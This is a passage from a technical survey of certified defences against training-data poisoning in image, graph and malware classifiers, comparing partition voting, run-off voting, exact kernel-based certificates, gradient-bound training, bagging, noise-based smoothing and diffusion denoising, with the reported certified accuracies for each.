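| MNIST | Whole examples | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 insertions or deletions |
| MNIST | Labels | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 flips |
| CIFAR-10 | Whole examples | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 insertions or deletions |
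| CIFAR-10 | Labels | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 flips |
| Traffic signs | Whole examples | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 insertions or deletions |
| Traffic signs | Labels | 400 | 98 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 flips |

The vote can be much more accurate than the individual classifiers. On MNIST, an average classifier trained on 20 images is right only half the time, but the wrong votes are split among nine other digits, so the right digit usually wins.

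Label smoothing reaches 50% certified accuracy at 175 flips on CIFAR-10 and at fewer than 200 on MNIST. Partition voting reaches it at more than twice as many flips on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on MNIST. The MNIST gap is partly due to the weak features that Rosenfeld and colleagues used for that dataset. The CIFAR-10 comparison is fairer because both defences used SimCLR features. Smoothing is also at a disadvantage on both datasets because they have ten classes.

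Levine and Feizi also tested a special version on MNIST ones and sevens. They divided the 13,007 training images into two clusters without using the labels. Each base classifier then used a single labelled image to decide which cluster contains the ones. The vote is right on 95.5% of the test images, and all of these predictions are certified against 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels. Smoothing certifies less than 70% of the test images at 2,000 flips.

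This result reflects the dataset more than the defence. The clustering has already separated the ones from the sevens, and the labels only determine which cluster is which. An attacker who flips enough labels to reverse the vote therefore reverses every prediction.

Certified accuracy is computed as if the attacker could choose a different attack for each test image. Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters for attacks of one insertion or deletion. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, certified accuracy was 67.9%. If the attacker had to choose a single change for the whole test set, accuracy would be at least 68.8%. The difference is small, but it could be larger for bigger attacks, which they did not measure.

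### Why changed inputs are so much harder

On CIFAR-10, the median certificate covers 392 flipped labels but only nine insertions or deletions. Votes are counted the same way in both cases, and the gap comes from how well each classifier can learn from its partition.

No certificate from this method can exceed k/2, because an attacker who controls half the votes can at least force a tie. A large certified radius therefore needs many partitions, which leaves few examples in each. With 1,000 partitions, each CIFAR-10 classifier gets 50 photographs, or about five from each class. If the attacker can change only labels, the classifier can also use features learned from all 50,000 photographs, and its average accuracy is 75.8%. If the attacker can change whole examples, the classifier learns only from its own 50 photographs, and its average accuracy drops to 23.2%.

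Adding partitions can therefore reduce certified robustness. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 partitions to 250 lowered the median certified robustness against insertions and deletions from nine to five. With 1,000 partitions, the vote was right on only 44.5% of test images, so certified accuracy was below 50% at every attack size. For traffic signs, doubling the partitions from 50 to 100 lowered the median from 20 to four.

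MNIST mostly avoids this problem because handwritten digits are simple enough to learn from a few examples. Better preprocessing can help on harder datasets. Evening out the lighting in the traffic-sign images raised the median from 20 to 23 with 50 partitions, because the images in each partition no longer had to cover so many lighting conditions.

The number of partitions is often the only limit on how many label flips can be certified. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, the median certified number of flips was 25, the most possible with 50 votes. Each classifier was trained on 1,000 labels, so several flips would probably not have changed its vote, but the certificate assumes that one flip is enough. Mohgaonkar and colleagues relax this assumption by examining how each classifier was trained.

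Some datasets have too few labels to divide. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied networks of linked items in which only some items are labelled. One of their datasets, Cora-ML, has seven classes. Even if 40% of its items are labelled, 281 partitions leave an average of four labels in each, so most classifiers are trained without any examples of some classes. With only 80 partitions, the vote's accuracy was close to 40%, compared with about 79% for a single model trained on all the data.

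The links cause a similar problem if the attacker can change them. When Gosch and colleagues divided the links among more than 50 partitions, hardly any items in a partition remained connected. The classifiers then do little better than a model that ignores links, which is already immune to changes in them.

They remedy this by filling in the missing data separately for each partition. A model trained on the partition's few labels predicts more, and the final classifier also trains on the most confident predictions. Another model can add likely links in the same way. The proof still holds because the extra labels and links depend only on the partition's own data and on data the attacker cannot change. Gosch and colleagues report better certificates against both kinds of attack on several datasets.

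### Finite Aggregation

Wang and colleagues use each training example in several classifiers to get more out of the same training set. One poisoned example can therefore change several votes, but the total number of votes grows by the same factor, so the share that one example can influence stays the same.

Finite Aggregation splits the data into kd small buckets, where the defender chooses d. It then trains kd classifiers, each on d buckets, and uses each bucket in d classifiers. Every classifier still trains on about 1/k of the data, as in the original method, and so has about the same accuracy. Setting d = 1 gives the original method.

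The benefit comes from a more precise count of what a poisoned example can achieve. The original certificate assumes that each one takes a vote from the leading class and gives it to the rival, which cuts the lead by two. In Finite Aggregation, a bucket supplies d classifiers, and they rarely all vote for the leader:

- A classifier that votes for the leader can cost the leader two votes of its lead.
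- A classifier that votes for a third class can cost it one.
- A classifier that already votes for the rival costs it nothing.

The defender adds up these losses for each bucket, assumes that the attacker poisons the buckets with the largest totals, and finds how many poisoned buckets it would take to overturn the lead.

In the earlier example, 60% of the classifiers vote for "cat", 24% for "bird" and 16% for other classes. If the classifiers trained on each bucket split in the same proportions, a poisoned example would reduce the lead of "cat" over "bird" by an average of 1.36 votes for each classifier it reaches, instead of 2. For large enough d, the certified radius would rise from 8 to 13. The gains are smaller in practice because real buckets vary and the certificate must hold even if the attacker picks the worst ones. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 16, the new count increased the certified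 radius for 23% of test images, usually by one. On MNIST with k = 1,200 and d = 32, it increased the radius for 58% of images, by an average of 18.

Compared with the original method at the same k, Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed. All three gains required d = 32, which means training 32 times as many classifiers. The largest gain on CIFAR-10, from 46.4% to 50.3% at an attack size of 10, required 1,600 trained networks instead of 50.

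### Run-off election

An improvement that needs less computation is to use information that the original vote count discards. In the example, eight classifiers vote for neither "cat" nor "bird", so how they rank those two classes doesn't affect the result. But a neural network gives every class a score, so the defender can check which of the two each classifier scores higher.

*Run-Off Election* uses these scores to hold a second round. The first round picks the two classes with the most votes, and in the second, every classifier votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. If six of the eight spare classifiers prefer "cat", it wins the second round by 36 to 14, and the attacker needs 11 switched votes instead of nine to reverse the result. If six of them prefer "bird", "cat" wins by only 32 to 18, and seven switched votes are enough. The second round therefore helps only when the spare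 classifiers mostly favour the leader.

The certificate is harder to compute because the attacker has more ways to change the prediction. They could reverse the result of the second round, or keep "cat" out of it by raising two other classes above "cat" in the first. They could also help a third class overtake "bird" and then beat "cat" in the run-off, which might mean taking votes away from "bird". The method finds a lower bound on the number of poisoned samples each route requires and bases the certificate on the smallest of these bounds.

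Adding a run-off to the original method raised certified accuracy by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST, 4.17 on CIFAR-10 and 4.02 on traffic signs. These are the largest gains in the paper's results tables; the figures in its text are lower for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The gains tend to be larger for bigger attacks. For small attacks, certified accuracy sometimes falls slightly, because classifiers that got an image wrong may not have reliable second choices either.

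The run-off requires no extra training. With 250 partitions on CIFAR-10, training took about three hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16. Which method certifies more depends on the size of the attack. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, Finite Aggregation with d = 32 has a certified accuracy of 61.3% at an attack size of 5, compared with 59.8% for the run-off. At an attack size of 20, the run-off has the higher certified accuracy, at 21.3% compared with 19.9%.

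*Run-Off Election* also reports an improvement of more than 27 points over Finite Aggregation on CIFAR-10, with 50 partitions and an attack size of 20. Most of this gain came from training 32 networks on each partition and averaging their scores to get a single, more accurate base classifier. Averaging alone raised certified accuracy to 47.0%, and the run-off added less than one point. Averaging 16 networks instead of 32 gave only 26.0%. On traffic signs, going from 16 to 32 networks changed certified accuracy by less than one point, so the large gain on CIFAR-10 needs confirmation.

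## Exact and white-box certificates

Vote counting assumes that a single flipped label can change any base classifier's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. Suppose three classifiers vote A, A and B in a two-class problem. A leads by one vote, so vote counting certifies zero flips. But if the defender knows that changing either A vote takes at least four flips, the prediction is safe against three.

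A black-box certificate uses only the classifiers' votes, while a white-box certificate also uses how each classifier learns from its labels. Vote counting pessimistically assumes that an attacker can alter any vote by changing one training example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, call this the unit-cost assumption and relax it by counting how many training examples an attacker must change to alter each classifier's vote. With two classes, the attacker starts with the votes that take the fewest changes. Suppose four of five classifiers vote A, and altering their votes takes 3, 4, 5 and 6 changes. The attacker must alter two of these votes, which takes at least seven changes, so the certificate covers six changes, compared with one for vote counting.

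It is hard to calculate how many training examples an attacker must change to alter a model's prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their method only against attackers who delete examples, because few learners let a defender calculate this number for insertions as well. For label flips, the defender would have to know how a network would behave after training on every possible labelling.

### LabelCert: solving the attacker's problem

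*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for very wide networks with a method called LabelCert. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it with the hinge loss becomes equivalent to training a support vector machine with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel. The kernel is large for two inputs if a training step on one would strongly affect the network's output on the other.

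With labels of +1 and −1, the prediction for a test input t is the sign of

∑ᵢ αᵢyᵢQ(t, i),

where Q(t, i) is the similarity between t and training example i. Training chooses the weights αᵢ, each between zero and a limit C. A smaller C means stronger regularisation. A flipped label changes one yᵢ directly, but it can also change every weight.

The attacker therefore has to choose labels that reverse the sign of the score, while the weights solve the training problem for those same labels. LabelCert turns this into a single optimisation problem:

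1. Replace the training problem with its optimality conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold only at a solution. This works because the training problem is convex.
2. Replace each product of a label and a weight with a new variable. Because the label is +1 or −1 and the weight has known limits, a few linear inequalities can describe the product exactly.
3. Give the result to a solver for mixed-integer linear programmes, which are problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver finds the labelling that pushes the score furthest towards the other class.

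If the score keeps its sign, no attack of the chosen size can change the prediction. Otherwise, the solver has found an attack that works. LabelCert gives the exact answer instead of a lower bound because none of its steps is an approximation.

The programme has three binary variables for each training label, and solving it can take exponential time. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe LabelCert as practical only for datasets with a few hundred training points.

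Sabanayagam and colleagues applied exact certification to networks of linked items, where labels are usually scarce. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labelled items, certified accuracy against one flipped label was 79.1% for the best of several architectures, 52.8% for another popular design, and 22.7% for a neural network that ignores the links. Because the certificate is exact, these gaps reflect the models themselves rather than a bound that is looser for some architectures.

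With four flips, an attacker who could choose a different attack for each test item could change any prediction on this dataset. Sabanayagam and colleagues also computed a collective certificate, which assumes the attacker must choose one set of flips for the whole test set. Over 40% of predictions then stayed the same for each architecture they plotted. This gap is far wider than the gap of less than a percentage point that Wang and colleagues measured for a single change on CIFAR-10. The collective figures are fairly rough because they come from samples of 50 test items. They also count unchanged predictions whether or not they are correct.

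### ScaLabelCert: making the weights independent of the labels

Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid the integer programme by regularising more strongly. Their method, ScaLabelCert, chooses C small enough that

C × maxᵢ ∑ⱼ |Q(i, j)| ≤ 1.

Training minimises an objective whose slope with respect to each weight αᵢ is at most C∑ⱼ|Q(i, j)| − 1. If C∑ⱼ|Q(i, j)| ≤ 1 for every i, the slope is never positive, so increasing a weight never makes the objective worse. Every weight therefore rises to its limit C, whatever the labels are.

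The prediction is then a weighted vote in which each training example supports its own label in proportion to its similarity to the test input. Flipping an example's label moves its contribution to the other label, so the best attack is a greedy one that flips the label with the largest contribution first, then the next largest, until the prediction changes. Counting these flips gives the exact certified radius, and most of the computation is sorting the contributions.

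In the earlier example with 1,000 equal weights, this count certifies all 300 flips that the prediction survives, at least twice as many as the simple label-smoothing formula does.

ScaLabelCert also covers kernel regression, which corresponds to a very wide network trained on squared error. Its weights don't depend on the labels at any regularisation strength λ, as in the least-squares learner that Rosenfeld and colleagues used. But computing the weights requires the similarity between every pair of training examples, or 2.5 billion numbers for the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10.

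With more than two classes, the model computes a score for each class, and a similar greedy calculation gives the exact certified radius of a single model. Finding the fewest training-data changes needed to switch the prediction to one particular class is NP-hard, because that class must outscore every other class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use upper and lower bounds on this number, and the resulting bounds on the ensemble's certificate were nearly identical in most of their experiments.

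### EnsembleCert: combining the partitions

EnsembleCert, a method by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, improves the certificate for partition voting by using the number of training-data changes needed to flip each vote. With several classes, the attacker cannot simply target the votes that take the fewest changes to flip, because that number depends on which class the vote moves to.

Suppose five classifiers cast three votes for "cat", one for "bird" and one for "dog", with ties going to the class that comes first in the alphabet. The costs are:

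- nine flips to change a "cat" voter to "bird";
- three flips to change a "cat" voter to "dog";
- two flips to change the "dog" voter to "bird";
- four flips to change the "bird" voter to "dog".

Changing one "cat" voter directly to "bird" takes nine flips and produces a 2–2 tie, which "bird" wins. Changing a "cat" voter to "dog" and the "dog" voter to "bird" produces the same tie with five flips. Making "dog" win would take at least six. The prediction is therefore safe against up to four flips, although vote counting does not certify it against even one.

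In general, the attacker has a few options for each classifier, each of which requires some number of flips and changes the lead by some amount. Finding the combination that removes the lead with the fewest flips is a version of the knapsack problem. It is easy to solve here because the lead is never larger than the number of classifiers. For each rival class, the time required grows with the square of the number of partitions.

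The calculation only has to check whether the rival overtakes the current winner. If a third class finishes first instead, the attack has still changed the prediction, and the calculation for that class will find an attack that is no larger.

### Whether partitioning helps

Levine and Feizi got their largest certificates against label flips by dividing the data among hundreds or thousands of classifiers. White-box certificates can be larger with far fewer partitions. For strongly regularised kernel regression on CIFAR-10 (λ = 100), Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a median of 219 flips with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. Vote counting could not have certified more than five flips with 10 partitions. On MNIST, with λ = 0.1, the median was 356 flips with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200.

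Partitioning can reduce robustness because it lets an attacker target only some of the classifiers. In the example with 1,000 equal weights, suppose the defender divides the data into 10 partitions, each with 80 labels for the winning class and 20 against. If ties go to the current winner, the attacker needs 31 flips to change one classifier's vote and must change six votes. That takes 186 flips, so the certified radius falls from 300 to 185.

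The effect of adding partitions depends on how stable the base classifier is. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.01, the median certified number of flips rose almost in proportion to the number of partitions. The trend reversed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. With weak regularisation, a few flips can change a classifier even if it has plenty of data, so it is nearly right to assume that one flip is enough, and adding classifiers helps. With strong regularisation, a classifier trained on more data can withstand more flips, so dividing the data loses some of that resistance. For the support vector machine, the number of partitions made little difference on CIFAR-10, up to the point where white-box and black-box certificates coincided.

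Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that single models had significantly higher certified accuracy than ensembles of the same type of model across several datasets and learners, including the smoothed linear classifier. For kernel regression on MNIST ones and sevens, the single model's certified accuracy was still almost 80% at the attack size where the best ensemble's reached zero. On CIFAR-10, a single support vector machine had what they call non-trivial certified accuracy for up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi could certify nothing beyond 500 flips, the most that vote counting allows with 1,000 partitions.

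The best reported medians for partition voting are still higher than those for a few partitions with white-box certificates. Levine and Feizi's ensembles reached a median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 and 645 on MNIST, compared with 219 and 356 for Mohgaonkar and colleagues' small ensembles. The comparison also favours Mohgaonkar and colleagues, who take the median over correctly classified test images only, while Levine and Feizi require half of all test images to be both correct and certified. Both groups used the same type of pre-trained features, so the difference probably comes mainly from the base classifiers. The evidence suggests that partitioning harms learners that are already stable, but a defender who can choose any learner may still do better with many partitions.

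### What the exactness covers

LabelCert and ScaLabelCert are exact for the kernel machine, which matches a neural network only at infinite width. If the network's narrowest layer has width w, its output differs from the kernel machine's by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches one as w grows. The factor ln(w)/√w shrinks slowly, from 0.22 at a width of 1,000 to 0.014 at a width of one million. To certify a particular finite network, a defender would have to show that its scores stay further apart than this maximum difference under every allowed labelling. Deploying the kernel machine itself would be simpler.

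The CIFAR-10 results also don't cover neural networks in general, because the network used has one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, so it computes a linear function of its input features. Levine and Feizi's feature extractor does most of the image recognition before this step, so this certificate also depends on trusted features.

Strong regularisation can reduce accuracy. In the support vector machine, it gives every training example the same weight, however informative or redundant it is. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested a range of C values on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy remained competitive when C was small enough for their theorem, but accuracy may fall more on other tasks.

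The condition on C depends only on the inputs, so the defender can satisfy it without using labels. Choosing λ by cross-validation on untrusted labels would create the same gap as in the label-smoothing experiments.

### Bounding every model that training could reach

A defender who wants to certify an ordinary finite network can follow its training instead. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keep a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, wide enough to contain every value that an attack could produce. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, starts with both limits at the parameter's initial value and updates them with each batch of training data:

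1. Bound each example's gradient over all parameter values within the current limits.
2. Find how much further each gradient could move if the attacker changed that example.
3. For each parameter, assume that the attacker changes the n examples that would have the greatest effect on it.
4. Update the limits using the largest and smallest average gradients that could result.

After training, the defender bounds the network's score for each class over all the remaining parameter values. The defender certifies the prediction if the predicted class's lowest possible score exceeds the highest possible score of every other class.

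This typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training and requires no change to the learner, but the bounds loosen at every step. This is partly because the method chooses the n worst examples separately for each parameter, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. Wider parameter bounds also allow a wider range of gradients at the next step, which widens the bounds again.

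A model with one parameter w shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each training step moves w a tenth of the way towards a fixed target y, so that w becomes w − 0.1(w − y). If an early attack shifts w by 1, the effect shrinks by 10% at each later step and is about 0.005 after 50 steps. But the method updates the lower limit on w with the largest possible gradient, which occurs at the upper limit, and the upper limit with the smallest, which occurs at the lower limit. The distance between the limits therefore grows by 10% at each step, from 1 to about 117 after 50 steps, even if the attacker does nothing more.

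The bounds are looser for deeper networks and for the standard loss used in problems with many classes. Sosnin and colleagues often had to use larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual to get a meaningful guarantee. Larger batches help because at most n examples in each batch are poisoned, so their share of the average gradient falls as the batch grows. A certificate for n label flips in each batch also covers n flips in the whole dataset, but it has to allow for an attacker who can flip n labels in every batch.

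On MNIST with flipped labels, the method certified more than label smoothing only for small attacks. Sosnin and colleagues found no setting where it beat partition voting, though they point out that partition voting needed an ensemble of 3,000 models. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues compared the method with ScaLabelCert by training a single linear layer for two passes through the data. ScaLabelCert gave much higher certified accuracy at every setting they tried, although the two models were not identical.

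Parameter bounds are more useful for short fine-tuning runs. Sosnin and colleagues retrained the final layers of a model that separates normal from abnormal eye scans so that it would recognise an additional disease. Each batch contained 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 labels in each batch could be wrong.

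The bounds can also provide what EnsembleCert needs, which is a lower bound on the number of flips required to change each base classifier's vote. The defender increases the number of flips until the classifier's certificate fails, and uses that number as the lower bound. Mohgaonkar and colleagues did this for linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 and certified substantially more than vote counting did. They tested only small numbers of partitions because repeating the calculation for each attack size took a lot of computation.

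*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* avoids both the loose bounds and the assumption of infinite width by encoding the attacker's changes, every gradient step and the final prediction in a single mixed-integer quadratic programme. The solution is the worst possible attack on that training run. The experiments so far cover only small models.

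## When the attacker can change inputs as well as labels

Label smoothing, ScaLabelCert and the label-flip version of partition voting all assume that the attacker does not change the training inputs. This assumption allows much larger certificates, as the partition voting results on CIFAR-10 showed.

The assumption that an attacker can change only labels is most plausible when outsiders label a fixed archive. For example, a hospital might send ten years of stored scans to a contractor for labelling and train on its own copies of the images. The contractor could then return false labels but could not alter the scans used for training.

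The assumption fails when the same people supply both inputs and labels. A spammer writes the messages that a filter learns from, and people who post images online usually choose the captions too. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni give an example from malware detection in *BagFlip*. An attacker adds a distinctive line of code to harmless programs, and the detector learns to treat that line as a sign of safety. The attacker then adds the same line to malware. Every training label is correct, so a certificate against label flips gives no protection, however large its radius.

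### What trusted features require

The label-only methods usually train on features extracted by another model. When they do, the attacker must have no influence over that model, even if the archive is clean.

Which data a defender must trust depends on where the features came from. In the experiments by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the features for CIFAR-10 and the full MNIST dataset came from the training images, so those features are safe if the images are. The features for Dogfish came from ImageNet photographs and those for IMDB came from Google News text, so a defender would also have to trust those outside collections.

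If an extractor is trained on scraped data, an attacker may be able to poison it in a way that a label-flipping certificate does not cover. For example, the attacker could make the extractor give any scan with a small mark in one corner the features of a healthy patient. Even if the hospital's scans and labels were all genuine, and the certificate correctly showed that hundreds of label flips could not change a prediction, the mark would still make a diseased scan look healthy. The certificate covers only changes to the labels with the extractor held fixed, so it cannot detect a fault in the extractor.

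### Whether a label certificate covers clean-label attacks

The proof behind label smoothing assumes the features are fixed, so it does not support Rosenfeld and colleagues' claim that their certificate also covers clean-label attacks. A small example shows how much more an attacker can do by changing an input than by flipping a label.

Suppose there are 100 training examples, each with a single feature equal to 1. Eighty have the label 1 and twenty have the label 0. For a test input whose feature is also 1, least squares without a penalty gives a score of 0.8, so the prediction is class 1. An attacker must flip 31 labels to bring the score below ½, and label smoothing with q = 0.01 certifies the prediction against nine flips.

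An attacker who can change inputs needs to alter only one example to change the prediction. They take an example labelled 0 and change its feature to 8, leaving the label as it is. The fitted slope is the sum of each feature times its label, divided by the sum of the squared features. The numerator stays at 80, but the denominator rises from 100 to 163, so the score falls to 0.49 and the prediction changes.

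Limiting features to a length of 1 would prevent this attack, but a changed input could still do more damage than a flipped label. Changing the feature from 1 to −1 in an example labelled 1 lowers the score by 0.02, while flipping the label lowers it by 0.01. Sixteen such feature changes are enough to reverse the prediction.

The existing proof would cover altered images only if the extractor gave each one exactly the same features as the original, in which case the attack would have no effect. A useful extension would need a limit on how far altering an image can move its features, and a new proof of how such movements affect the weights.

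There is little reason to expect the features from real extractors to move only slightly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, describe attacks that make barely visible changes to correctly labelled images so that their features move close to those of a chosen target. The attacker typically computes these features with a public pre-trained network. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the Bullseye Polytope attack altered at most 500 of the 50,000 training images. When the attacker knew which network the victim was fine-tuning, the attack succeeded in all 100 trials.

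### Randomising the inputs

Several methods extend smoothing to attackers who change inputs. Each trains many models on randomised versions of the dataset and certifies the majority vote, but they randomise different things and place different limits on the attacker.

| Method | What it randomises | What the attacker may change | How it limits the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAB | Adds Gaussian noise to all training inputs and the test input | Training inputs and the test input | Total distance over the whole dataset |
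| Certified bagging | Draws a random sample of training examples for each model | Whole training examples | Number of examples |
| BagFlip | Draws a random sample, then randomly changes features and labels | Training examples and the test input | Number of examples, and number of features in each |
| Diffusion denoising | Adds Gaussian noise to all training images, then cleans them | Training images | Total distance over the whole dataset |

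#### RAB

Weber and colleagues published RAB in 2023 as a defence against backdoor attacks. It treats the whole training set as one vector and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each entry. Its certificate is the one Cohen and colleagues derived for noise on a single input. If the winning class has a vote share of p in a two-class problem, the prediction is safe against any change with a total length below σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

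The weakness of this approach is that all the changes count towards one total. With σ = 1 and a vote share of 99.9%, the limit is 3.09. Moving m images by a distance of 1 each gives a total of √m, so the certificate covers only nine such images. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, switching just one pixel from black to white moves an image by a distance of 1. Covering 900 images would take ten times as much noise, which would probably make the images unrecognisable.

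Zhang and colleagues cite RAB's published results on MNIST zeros and ones. Certified accuracy was 74.4% when the attacker could slightly alter the test image but not the training set. Certified accuracy was zero when the attacker could also make equally small changes to 1.5% of the training images.

#### Certified bagging

Bagging trains each model on k examples drawn at random, with replacement. Jia, Cao and Gong turned it into a certified defence in 2021. If the attacker changes m of the n training examples, the probability that a model's sample includes at least one of them is

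1 − (1 − m/n)^k.

The certificate assumes that the attacker completely controls any model whose training sample contains a changed example. The attacker could switch all of these models' votes from the leading class to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the lead is more than twice their share of the vote. If the attacker changes 100 of 60,000 examples and each model trains on a sample of 100, the probability that a sample contains a changed example is 15.4%, and the lead must exceed 30.7 percentage points.

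Even a unanimous vote has a lead of only 100 points, so with samples of 100, no prediction can be certified against changes to more than 0.69% of the data. Zhang and colleagues found that certified accuracy on MNIST fell to zero at about 0.66%. With 0.5% of the training set changed, or 300 images, bagging still had a certified accuracy of 66.8%. Partition voting's median of 509 insertions or deletions on MNIST covers only 254 replaced images. Bagging therefore appears stronger here against replacements, although its certificates rely on sampling.

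#### BagFlip

BagFlip combines resampling with noise. After drawing the examples for a model, it randomly changes each feature and label with a fixed probability. It can add the same noise to the test input to defend against a trigger. If a model's sample includes a poisoned example, the noise may hide the attacker's changes, so the certificate doesn't have to treat that model as compromised.

This helps most when the attacker can change very little in each example. If they can alter only one pixel per image, BagFlip has a certified accuracy of 46.2% on MNIST with 1% of the images changed. Plain bagging's certified accuracy falls to zero at a far smaller percentage. (Zhang and colleagues reduced the pixels to a few discrete values for these tests.) But if the attacker can alter eight pixels or more, plain bagging does better than this version of BagFlip, because the noise lowers accuracy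 and no longer hides enough of the attacker's changes.

BagFlip is much stronger than RAB against backdoor attacks on easy tasks. On MNIST zeros and ones, it has a certified accuracy of 84.6% when the attacker can alter one pixel in 3% of the training images and one in the test image. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset and on EMBER, a malware dataset, its certified radius against backdoors is almost zero. The EMBER result is discouraging because malware detectors have to resist triggers such as hidden code signatures.

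#### Diffusion denoising

Hong and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every training image, then remove it with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures. They train a classifier on the cleaned images, which are easier to learn from than the noisy ones, and repeat the process many times. The certified radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p). The proof treats the denoiser as fixed, so it would not cover an attacker who also influenced the denoiser's training data.

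The experiments used 10,000 models trained on CIFAR-10, with accuracies between 92% and 58% depending on the noise level. The certified radii are small compared with real attacks. Even if all 10,000 models agreed, the radius at a noise level of σ = 1 would be only about 3.2 at 99.9% confidence. The attacks tested moved up to 500 images by at least 3.5 each, for a combined ℓ2 length of about 78.

Yet denoising often stopped these attacks with just one trained model. When the victim fine-tuned a pre-trained network, a small amount of noise (σ = 0.1) cut the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 100% to 4% or less and hardly affected accuracy. Attacks on networks trained from scratch were harder to stop. At σ = 0.1, the strongest version of Witches' Brew still succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 71% without a defence. Raising σ to 0.25 reduced the success rate to 10%, but accuracy fell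 from 92% to 72%.

Hong and colleagues conclude that either current attacks are much weaker than they could be or the certificate is very loose. Until someone determines which is true, the low success rates are evidence only about seven known attacks, and a defender should not treat them as a guarantee. The certificate also does not cover backdoor attacks, because it applies only when the test image is unchanged.

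### Combining the limits in one certificate

Each of these methods originally needed its own proof. Rose and Oprea give a general procedure that covers any combination of resampling, noise on features, noise on labels and noise on the test input. The defender sets four separate limits on the attacker: how many training examples they can change, how far they can move each example's features, whether they can change its label, and how far they can move the test input. The attacker can replace examples but cannot insert or delete them.

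The procedure bounds how different the randomised dataset could look after an attack. It measures this with f-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two probability distributions that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence used for label smoothing. With random samples and Gaussian noise, it has three steps:

1. Suppose a model's sample contains s changed examples, each moved by at most b. Together they have moved by at most b√s, and the divergence depends only on this distance divided by the noise level σ. Call the resulting bound δ(b√s/σ).
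2. Average this bound over the possible values of s. If the attacker changed m of n examples, s has a binomial distribution, so the overall bound is τ = ∑ₛ Binom(s; k, m/n) δ(b√s/σ).
3. Find the worst vote shares that are possible within this divergence. If the leading class still wins, the prediction is safe.

The simplest divergence to use is total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. For Gaussian noise it is δ(r) = 2Φ(r/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The leading class can lose at most τ and the runner-up can gain at most τ, so the lead has to exceed 2τ.

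The next table applies this to 60,000 training examples, of which the attacker changes 600. Each model trains on a sample of 100 with σ = 0.5.

| How far the attacker can move each example | τ | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 58 points |
| 1 | 0.48 | 96 points |
| Any distance | 0.63 | 127 points (impossible) |
| 0.5, and the test input by 0.5 | 0.50 | Just over 100 points (impossible) |

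The third row is the certificate for plain bagging. The last row shows why triggers are hard to certify against. Resampling leaves out most of the poisoned training examples, but every model still receives the altered test input. If a trigger moves the test input by c, the distance in the first step becomes √(b²s + c²), which is not zero even for a sample with no poisoned examples. Only adding noise to the test input can reduce this part of the bound.

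#### What it certifies

Rose and Oprea were the first to certify bagging with Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise against attackers who can move each input only a limited distance. On MNIST, limiting each changed image to a distance of 1 gave much larger certified radii than bagging alone. The advantage nearly disappeared at a distance of 2, which an attacker can reach by switching four pixels from black to white.

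This agrees with the BagFlip results. Adding noise to the inputs strengthens the guarantee against slight alterations, but if an attacker can submit completely new images, a defender does better with plain resampling or partition voting. Rose and Oprea also found that plain bagging always had the highest accuracy when there was no attack.

The framework improves on RAB against backdoors because resampling greatly reduces the number of poisoned examples each model is trained on. On MNIST ones and sevens, changing 2% of the training set means changing about 260 images, but a sample of 100 contains only two of them on average. The framework's certified accuracy at that level was over 45%, while RAB's was trivial once more than 0.5% of the training set was changed.

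#### How tight it is

The method can give better bounds than those in the table above, which use only one measure of difference, total variation. Rose and Oprea mainly use hockey-stick divergences, which measure how far the probability of an event under one distribution can exceed β times its probability under the other. If the defender knows the exact divergence for every β, the certificate is the largest possible from vote shares alone.

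The averaging in the second step usually leaves the defender with only an upper bound. That step is exact if an observer could tell from the randomised dataset which examples were in the sample. This is true for plain bagging when all the examples are different, so the framework gives exactly the certificate that Jia and colleagues derived. With noise, an observer generally can't tell, and the certificate may be too small.

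BagFlip has the same weakness. The framework reproduces BagFlip's certificates exactly, but Rose and Oprea point out that BagFlip's proof allows for a learner that uses information about which examples were drawn. Ordinary learners don't use this information, so they may be more robust than the certificates guarantee.

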